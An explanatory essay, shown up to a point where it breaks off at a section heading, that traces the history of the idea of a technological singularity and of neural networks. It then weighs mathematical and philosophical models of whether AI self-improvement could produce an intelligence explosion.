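# The AI singularity and the argument from progress in neural networks

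## What are the singularity and connectionism?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines able to design better machines cause runaway growth in intelligence and leave human abilities far behind. Connectionism is the view that one can explain and build intelligence with networks of simple units that learn the strengths of the connections between them. The two ideas have separate histories, but many people now find an argument that combines them persuasive: artificial neural networks, the machines connectionists proposed, keep getting better, so they will one day match human researchers, and runaway growth will follow. Both terms have had more than one meaning, and the argument is hard to judge until those meanings are distinguished.

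### The word "singularity"

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function has no well-defined value. In the function y = 1/x, for example, y grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at x = 0. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down.

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing, and the passage contains nothing about intelligent machines. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity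 might lose its present curiosity about science, so the two men may well have been discussing cultural change in general.

Vinge (1993), a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, introduced the link between the singularity and superhuman minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he forecast that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought it could come from intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary technical progress, which without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of riches.

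Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with a little over four years left. He also described how the singularity could fail to happen. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers supposed, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware progress would level off early in the 21st century.

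Ray Kurzweil, an inventor with a long career in AI, brought the word "singularity" to a much larger readership in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued that technology evolves at an accelerating rate, with the pace of innovation doubling every decade. On that assumption, the twenty-first century would produce roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. The change he described involves biology and nanotechnology as well as AI, and it ends with people merging with their machines.

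Kurzweil's curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because an exponential such as 2ᵗ is finite at every time t. He concedes this in the 2005 chapter, where he says the growth only looks like a rupture to humans who have not enhanced themselves. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend the change, and he keeps his date of about 2045.

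The word had already come to cover several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007):

- Accelerating change is the claim that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong form the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
- The event horizon, a term for the boundary of a black hole, is the claim that smarter-than-human minds would make the future strange. In its strong form the future becomes wholly unpredictable, because anyone who could foresee a chess program's every move would have to play as well as the program. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Vinge.
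- The intelligence explosion, a phrase of the mathematician I. J. Good from 1965, is a feedback loop in which more intelligent designers produce still more intelligent designers.

The modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Suppose that someone extends today's computing trends to the year 2099, straight past the arrival of superhuman AI. The extrapolation assumes that the future stays predictable, which the strong event-horizon claim denies. It also assumes that superhuman designers would work at the old pace, which is just what believers in an intelligence explosion reject. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay also credits Vinge with coining the word, which overlooks Ulam.)

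People still switch between these meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, yet he described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" without a single tipping point. His claim about accelerating change could be true even if no intelligence explosion ever happened. From here on, "singularity hypothesis" means the intelligence-explosion claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until human history changes discontinuously. Faster computers or a future that is hard to predict would not be enough to make this hypothesis true.

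### How a neural network computes and learns

An artificial neural network is a highly simplified model of a brain. Its units represent nerve cells, and the weights on its connections represent the strengths of the synapses between those cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that the units all compute much the same simple function, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

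A single unit is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that it has to mark an email as spam if the message contains both the word "prize" and a link, and to let every other message through. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. Its second input, x₂, does the same for the link. Let the weights be w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.3, and let the threshold be 0.5. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and compares the sum with the threshold:

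output = 1 (spam) if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0.5, and otherwise 0.

A message with both features scores 0.9, and the unit correctly marks it as spam. But a message with the word and without the link scores 0.6, which is also above the threshold, so the unit marks a legitimate email as spam.

Learning is the correction of weights after mistakes like this one. A simple rule changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = 0.2 × (correct output − actual output) × xᵢ.

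The correct output was 0 and the actual output was 1, so w₁ changes by 0.2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −0.2 and drops to 0.4. The second input was 0 and did not contribute to the mistake, so w₂ stays at 0.3. Now the word alone scores 0.4 and the message gets through. The link alone scores 0.3, a message with neither feature scores 0, and a message with both scores 0.7, which still counts as spam. After one correction, the unit classifies all four cases correctly, and nobody had to write the rule "both features" into it. Real tasks need far more than one correction, and a large modern network has many billions of weights.

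A single unit cannot learn some tasks, however long it is trained. One is "exclusive or" (XOR), which requires the unit to fire when exactly one of the two features is present. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so its threshold θ cannot be negative. It must fire for each feature alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the unit fire when both features are present, which is wrong.

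A layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit, EITHER, fires when at least one feature is present, and another, BOTH, fires only when the two occur together. The output unit gives the signal from EITHER a weight of +1 and the signal from BOTH a weight of −1. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when exactly one feature is present. Researchers call the units in the middle "hidden units".

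Hidden units are harder to train because a wrong answer at the output does not show which earlier weights caused it. The standard solution is the backpropagation algorithm. The designer first replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The algorithm then works backwards from the error, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, it shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If training on many examples succeeds, the network also handles cases outside its training set.

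### The waves of connectionism and the symbolic rival

Threshold units go back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that networks of idealised nerve cells, each either firing or silent, can compute logical functions. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, which, unlike their networks, could learn. Kurzweil visited Rosenblatt in 1964, while still at high school, and tried out a version of the machine. It recognised printed letters even when he covered parts of them, but failed when he changed their size or font. Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, told him that more layers would help, but had not yet tried adding them.

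By then the field was in trouble. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had founded MIT's AI laboratory, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines cannot do. One proof showed that a simple perceptron cannot determine whether a drawing forms a single connected shape, which a person can easily see. Kurzweil, who had been Minsky's student, holds that the book ended most of the funding for connectionism. He mistakenly writes that XOR requires feedback, meaning connections that loop back. The network of EITHER and BOTH computes XOR without any loops. The remedy was a hidden layer, as Rosenblatt's remark about layers suggests, but researchers still lacked a practical way to train one.

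Most AI researchers in these years took the symbolic approach, in which programmers build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. One example is MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, which did at least as well as any of the physicians it was compared with in a 1979 evaluation that Kurzweil cites. One of its rules lists seven conditions, including that the patient has meningitis and that the infection is fungal, and concludes with a strength of 0.5 that a certain fungus is not among the causes. A doctor can read such a rule and dispute it. Nothing in a neural network can be read this way. Everything the spam filter has learned is in the numbers 0.4 and 0.3, and in a network with billions of weights, nobody can simply read off the reason for an answer.

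Rule-based systems ran into trouble as they grew, a problem Kurzweil calls the "complexity ceiling". A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each subset is a combination that might cause a fault. Ten rules give 1,023 combinations and a hundred give more than 10³⁰, so at some point fixing one fault causes more than one new fault. The arithmetic is right, but it counts possible interactions, and Kurzweil does not show what share of them cause faults. The labour of writing the rules is easier to document. Cyc, a project begun in 1984, set out to encode common sense by hand, which meant spelling out millions of obvious facts, such as that a dropped egg will break.

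Neural networks came back in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units to pick out useful features, and other researchers soon applied the method. Kurzweil largely skips this wave in his history and describes connectionism as neglected until the mid-2010s, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of its successes. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, learned to pronounce English text, progressing from noise to babble to fairly good speech. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a vocabulary of 23 words, and it learned to make a verb agree with its subject even when a clause separated them.

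These networks were small, and larger ones needed more data and computing power than researchers had. Computing has since become far cheaper, and Kurzweil estimates that a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computation in 2016 as in 1969. In 2012 a network with many layers won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning, the training of such networks, soon became the dominant method in AI.

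Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continue this line of work. Most of them use the transformer, a 2017 design in which the network learns how much each word in a passage bears on the others. Their basic training resembles Elman's exercise on a vastly larger scale. The network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems.

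### A theory of the mind and a way of building machines

Connectionism combines a claim about explaining intelligence with a claim about building it, and either could be true without the other. In cognitive science, connectionism is the theory that human thinking is the shifting activity of a network that stores its knowledge in connection strengths. The rival "classical" theory is that the mind works on strings of symbols according to rules, much as a digital computer does. The engineering claim is only that artificial networks can produce intelligence, whether or not human intelligence works the same way.

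In 1986, Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it learned 460 of them in about 200 rounds of training. An engineer would have asked how often the network was right, but psychologists cared at least as much about its errors, because for a while it produced forms like "broked", and children pass through a similar stage. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network did badly on some regular verbs outside its training. They took this as a sign that it had never learned the rule, a conclusion that a high score on familiar verbs could not have ruled out.

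There are also reasons to doubt that brains learn as these networks do. It is far from clear that the brain has the reverse connections that backpropagation would need. Training a network also takes an enormous number of repetitions, whereas a child can learn what a Segway is from seeing one and hearing its name once. Some researchers have devised more brain-like procedures that approximate backpropagation, so the gap may narrow. Even then, the classical theory could still be true. Implementational connectionists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, accept that the brain is a neural network but hold that, at a more abstract level of description, it runs a symbolic processor.

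The success of language models is strong evidence that neural networks can do certain kinds of intellectual work, but by itself it is much weaker evidence about how human minds operate. The singularity hypothesis depends only on the claim about what neural networks can do, if it depends on neural networks at all. A machine could start an intelligence explosion by doing AI research even if its methods were nothing like human thought.

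## What would an intelligence explosion require?

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides the singularity hypothesis into three parts. The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents, its growth accelerates over a sustained period, and it reaches a discontinuity when humanity's fate rests largely with machines far more intelligent than people. Intelligence may not form a single scale, but Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that it does, to focus on its growth.

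The size of the discontinuity determines how long the growth has to last. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two advocates whom Thorstad cites, set the minimum at a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the calculations below use ten doublings as a target. A burst of growth that ended after two doublings would be remarkable in the history of computing but too small to count as a singularity.

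### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth can accelerate in absolute or relative terms. If a quantity rises from 1 to 2 in one year and from 2 to 4 in the next, its absolute growth speeds up from 1 unit a year to 2, but its relative growth rate stays constant because it doubles each year. Exponential growth like this accelerates only in absolute terms, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

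*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving AI, derives all of these shapes from one equation:

rate of change of A = k × Aᵖ.

Here A is the AI's capability, k sets the pace, and p measures how strongly current capability feeds back into further progress. With p = 0, capability has no effect on the pace and growth is linear. With p = 1, growth is exponential. With any p above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. The table compares three curves that all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

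| Growth | 2 years | 3 years | 3.5 years | 4 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 11 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | none |

For the first two years, these curves are hard to tell apart. The exponential curve takes until year twenty to grow a thousandfold, while the hyperbolic curve does so about a day and a half before the end of year four. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

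The hyperbolic row corresponds to a well-known argument. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI programs take over the research behind it. After the first doubling, the programs think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, then three months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. This result depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If the work gets harder as fast as the researchers speed up, every doubling still takes two years.

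### Good, Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The original argument for an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated to 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This argument does not rely on growth curves. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

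A machine could be better than any human at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself, so the argument needs another step. Suppose people have built M₁, the best machine they can build. If M₁ is a better designer than they are, it can build something better than the best they can build, and therefore better than M₁. This new machine, M₂, is a better designer than M₁, and the same reasoning yields M₃.

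Even if every step of this argument is right, it shows only that each machine is more intelligent than the last, and a series can rise forever without rising by much. Suppose M₂ is 10% more intelligent than M₁, M₃ is 5% more intelligent than M₂, M₄ is 2.5% more intelligent than M₃, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in this series is more intelligent than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than M₁.

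Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. His argument runs from AI at the human level to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and from AI+ to AI++, the machine that stands to humans as humans stand to mice. Its premises are:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters. These include disasters, disinclination to build the machines, and structural obstacles such as diminishing returns, which Hutter lists in his summary. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that disinclination is the most likely defeater, though neither thinks it very likely.

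The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, the premise that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the shrinking series above. If M₂ is 10% more intelligent than M₁, then M₃ must be at least 10% more intelligent than M₂, and after 73 such steps the latest machine is more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first. An explosion also requires the steps to be short, which the thesis does not specify. 73 steps take about six years at one month per step, but 146 years at two years per step.

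Chalmers supports the thesis with an example in which a small difference in design ability made a huge difference in what was designed. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average human's led to nothing of importance.

Thorstad makes two objections to the Turing example. The first is that it is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can agree that returns were high in the 1930s and 1940s. They deny that returns stay high through dozens of rounds of self-improvement, and one early observation is no evidence about later returns. The second objection is that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not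 design computers.

Chalmers partly answers the charge of switching by noting that his argument would work equally well with some other capacity in place of intelligence. That seems right about the thesis, since a feedback loop needs only design ability that produces more design ability, whatever its relation to intelligence in general. But it does not save the Turing example because, as Thorstad replies, it is far from obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything. It is also not obvious that the gap between Turing and the average person was small, since one might take the computer as proof that it was enormous.

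The Turing example should therefore count as almost no evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is left unsupported but not refuted. Thorstad argues that the thesis is false because good ideas tend to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish in the shallows are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Better researchers would still have only the harder ideas left to find, so Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline.

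Even if discoveries become harder to make, their pace can keep increasing if research ability grows quickly enough. Diminishing returns count against an explosion only if they outpace that growth, and a single anecdote about Turing is not enough to show whether they do.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this race into a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

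Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does its own design work, so optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises at a rate proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic.

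Bostrom uses the falling version. In his model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9, and approaches infinity at 18. One can recover these figures by supposing that human designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, that they keep working at the same rate, and that the AI starts out contributing exactly as much as they do. The time it takes to grow m-fold is then

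18 × log₂(2m ÷ (m + 1)) months.

For m = 2, this gives 7.5 months. The next two doublings take 4.7 and 2.7 months, and the total approaches 18 months as m grows without limit.

So much depends on recalcitrance that Bostrom needs good reasons to expect it to be low. Three of his reasons describe improvements that could plausibly happen:

- If the first human-level AI is a computer emulation of a human brain, engineers could quickly simplify it and run it faster.
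- A system could absorb a great deal more knowledge, for instance by reading the whole Library of Congress.
- Its owners could give it more and better hardware.

Thorstad accepts all three as possible but denies that any of them would keep recalcitrance low for long. Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain emulations may soon meet diminishing returns. The contents of the Library of Congress are already part of humanity's collective knowledge, and they have increased humanity's abilities only to a limited extent. This last argument is a little too quick, since no single person has read more than a small fraction of the library, and one mind that held all of it might see connections that millions of separate readers miss. That possibility is a reason to expect a more capable system, but it is far from enough to expect a runaway one.

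Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system might cross some threshold of general reasoning and then apply that reasoning to itself. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. This is fair as criticism of Bostrom's forecast. Bostrom thinks it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence will take between minutes and years, and the mere possibility of a lucky insight doesn't justify that confidence.

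The remaining reason is historical. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thinks would be in line with Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software. Constant effort and exponential growth imply that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Thorstad replies that neither assumption fits the record. Effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts are also a poor measure of intelligence, since they rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

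The point about effort is a weaker objection than it seems, because the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling, while recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count by about three million. A doubling at the end of that period therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. If transistor counts did measure intelligence, recalcitrance would have fallen approximately as 1/I^0.8, nearly as steeply as Bostrom supposed. With optimization power proportional to I, his ratio would still give hyperbolic growth, with p at about 1.8.

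The argument therefore depends on the claim that intelligence lags behind hardware. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence grows like that, recalcitrance has risen sharply and Bostrom's model does not produce an explosion. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Neither scale directly measures what matters for the feedback loop, which is how much more AI research an improved machine gets done.

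### The returns parameter

Recent growth models try to measure that directly, and they assume diminishing returns. They track the efficiency of AI software rather than its intelligence, where efficiency means the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, and counting researchers is much easier than measuring intelligence.

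Let A be software efficiency and S the total research input to date, and choose units so that both start at 1. The returns parameter r is the number of times A doubles when S doubles once:

A = Sʳ, and therefore S = A^(1/r).

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that two researchers working in parallel get exactly twice as much done as one. Research input per month is then proportional to A. Compare any doubling of A with the one before it. The required research input is larger by a factor of 2^(1/r), because S = A^(1/r) and A is now twice as large at every stage. But twice as many researchers are supplying it. Each doubling therefore takes

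2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer. With a first doubling of 12 months, the results are as follows.

| r | Successive doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, … | about 40 months | about 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, … | 10 years | infinite |
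| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, … | 1,023 years | infinite |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so all the doublings together take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. At r = 0.5, the AI never stops improving, but the tenth doubling takes 512 years.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) gives the threshold an economic interpretation. When r is above 1, each round of progress adds more research capacity than the next round requires, and when r is below 1, it adds less. The calculation already includes the point of Thorstad's fishing pond, that ideas get harder to find. At r = 2, each doubling of efficiency requires about 41% more research than the one before it, but the number of researchers grows faster than that.

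Economists usually write the relation in a more general form, which comes from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and having to coordinate. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research, L is the stock of computers multiplied by A, and the equation again takes the form rate = k × Aᵖ, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ exceeds β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

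With no parallel penalty, λ = 1 and r = 1/β, and the general form reduces to the simple one. A penalty changes the timetable even when r stays the same. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but the first three doublings take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the full series adds up to about 75 months instead of 41. The size of the penalty for AI is hard to guess. Copies of one system might share the same blind spots and pursue the same ideas, or they might divide up the work far better than people do.

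The model holds the number of computers fixed, although a more productive economy could pay for more of them. It also leaves out the help that research in one sector gives to research in others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes both effects and finds that automation can offset diminishing returns through them. An r below 1 for software alone might therefore not rule out an explosion.

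A more basic omission is that nothing in the model becomes more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound because real systems could also get cleverer. Tadepalli thinks this simplification can also lead to overestimates. A model that counts only the quantity of research labour implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires both efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do at all to grow fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. His central estimate of the returns on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which covers almost everything from the bottom row of the table to beyond the top.

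Close to the threshold, the outcome is very sensitive to r. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take ten years at r = 1 and a little under eight years at r = 1.1. The two paths would look nearly the same for the first few years, but the r = 1.1 path reaches infinity after about sixteen years.

### Why the infinity belongs to the model

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which is now weeks away. The fit was reasonable, since the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 and its growth had been speeding up for a very long time. Growth then slowed, and Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

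The equation for AI goes wrong in a similar way if taken literally. On the r = 2 schedule, the 28th doubling would take less than an hour. But each new AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work, and a training run can last for months. The equation leaves out these delays and has every improvement, however small, speed up research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time from one system to the next the generation time, and proves that if it has a floor, however low, capability stays finite on every date. This is because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount of capability.

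Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by another route. In their delayed model, any fixed lag prevents capability from reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth with r above 1 is still very fast, because in the long run the logarithm of capability is multiplied by about r in each lag period. With r = 2 and a lag of six months, a system that had gone through ten doublings would have gone through about twenty after six months and about forty after a year.

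Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent an "intelligence singularity", in which intelligence would become infinite in finite time. He therefore distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. Today's computers are so far from the physical limits that he thinks an explosion could transform the world long before reaching them.

The singularity hypothesis requires only a period of explosive growth. A hyperbola can accurately describe ten or twenty doublings and be useless after that, much as an exponential describes the growth of bacteria in a dish until the food runs out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches a path of this kind. Human researchers first improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over the work, the generation time shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can shrink no further, progress becomes exponential again,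 now at machine speed, and finally levels off near some ceiling. The relative growth rate rises only while the generation time is shrinking. The equations do not determine how far capability rises before it reaches the ceiling, which is an empirical question.

A short run of data cannot show whether growth will diverge, because that depends on the whole relation between capability and progress, including at levels of capability nobody has seen. A measured r above 1 over some range is therefore only limited evidence that an explosion is under way, and a measured r below 1 would not show that an explosion can never happen. Thorstad objects that the Turing example is local while the claim is global, and the same objection applies to every estimate of r.

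### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answer the critics partly by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version includes the ambitious growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks. The weak version is only that a period of rapid progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety, though they think there is also evidence for the strong one. So far, this report has used "singularity hypothesis" to mean the strong version.

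The weak version can be true even when r is below 1. Suppose that human researchers have been doubling software efficiency every 12 months, and that automation then suddenly multiplies research input by ten. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The first doubling after automation takes 1.2 months, the second 2.4 and the third 4.8, so efficiency grows eightfold in 8.4 months. At the old pace, that would have taken three years. The fourth doubling takes 9.6 months and the fifth takes 19.2, which is slower than before automation. No explosion has occurred, since growth slowed from the first doubling onwards. But anyone who had counted on having three years to test the new systems or pass laws about them would have had less than nine months.

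This makes the weak version worrying. On the philosophical debate as a whole, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

The strong version needs returns to stay above 1, or some other feedback to have the same effect, through perhaps ten doublings or more. Generation time must also keep falling for most of those doublings, and the quantity that grows must be one that would give machines control over the human future. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency might not be enough for that. The weak version needs a large jump in research input and room for a few more doublings.

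Diminishing returns are the main objection to the strong version, but they count much less against the weak one because they take time to accumulate. Bottlenecks are a problem for both versions. If a tenth of research time goes on steps that nobody can speed up, automating everything else makes research at most ten times as fast, and the jump in the example would be possible only if the other steps took no time. Both versions also assume AI that can do a large share of AI research, and the growth equations give no reason to expect such AI.

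## How is progress in neural networks supposed to support the singularity?

Many people expect AI that can do AI research because neural networks have improved so much, and they often pass from the networks to the explosion without spelling out the steps between. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, for instance, traces ChatGPT back to connectionist designs of the 1950s and 1960s and arrives at Good's intelligence explosion two sentences later. In its strongest form the argument has seven steps:

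1. The brain produces intelligence by learning in a network of simple units.
2. Artificial neural networks share the features of the brain that make this possible.
3. The performance of artificial networks improves reliably with scale, meaning their size, their training data and their compute.
4. Scale, and the efficiency with which developers use it, will keep growing for long enough.
5. Therefore artificial networks will reach human level.
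6. Human-level AI can do AI research.
7. Therefore an intelligence explosion will follow.

Step 2 is an analogy. Steps 3 and 4 are inductive, since they extend past trends into the future. The conclusion in step 5 is inductive too, because performance could improve with every increase in scale and still level off below human ability. Step 6 is nearly true by definition, since AI that couldn't do AI research would not count as human-level. Step 7 also needs the growth models' premise that each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round requires.

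Connectionism plays no part in the logic after step 5, since a symbolic program that could do AI research would serve just as well.

The brain and the trends support step 5 in different ways. The brain shows that some kind of network can have human-level intelligence and gives a rough idea of how much compute that takes, but it is not evidence that engineers are getting closer. The trends show steady improvement, but a falling error curve doesn't show how low the error must get for a network to be as capable as a person. Anyone who wants to predict a date has to get that target from another source.

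### The analogy with the brain

The small size of the genome is one reason to think that the brain's abilities come from learning. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) noted that an insect's genome has a few hundred million bits, enough to specify how each of its hundred thousand neurons connects. The human genome has only a few billion bits, for 100 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse stores one byte, as he supposed, the brain holds roughly a hundred thousand times as much information as the genome. Most of that information must come from outside the genome, and experience is the obvious candidate.

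This does not show that the brain starts out blank. A short genome can specify elaborate structure that makes some things very easy to learn, just as a short program can draw an intricate pattern. If evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that structure, a network without it may learn much less from the same experience.

Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, gave an unusually explicit argument for step 2 in a 2014 conference talk. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person can do in a tenth of a second takes no more than about ten neural steps in a row. If artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones, a large network with ten layers should be able to do it too. At most, this shows that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them. The argument also covers only what people do in an instant, such as recognising a face, whereas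 research takes months.

The analogy has held up fairly well for vision. Carlsmith (2020) reported in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* that networks could sort images into a thousand categories with roughly human accuracy, and that researchers could use them to predict activity in the visual cortex. He also noted that the networks failed on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool them.

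The analogy with the brain is weaker for learning. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest very roughly that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, judged by the computation a brain performs by adulthood. They present this gap as room for improvement, and it may well be, but it is also a reason to doubt that today's networks already have everything that matters about the brain.

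### How much computing power does a brain have?

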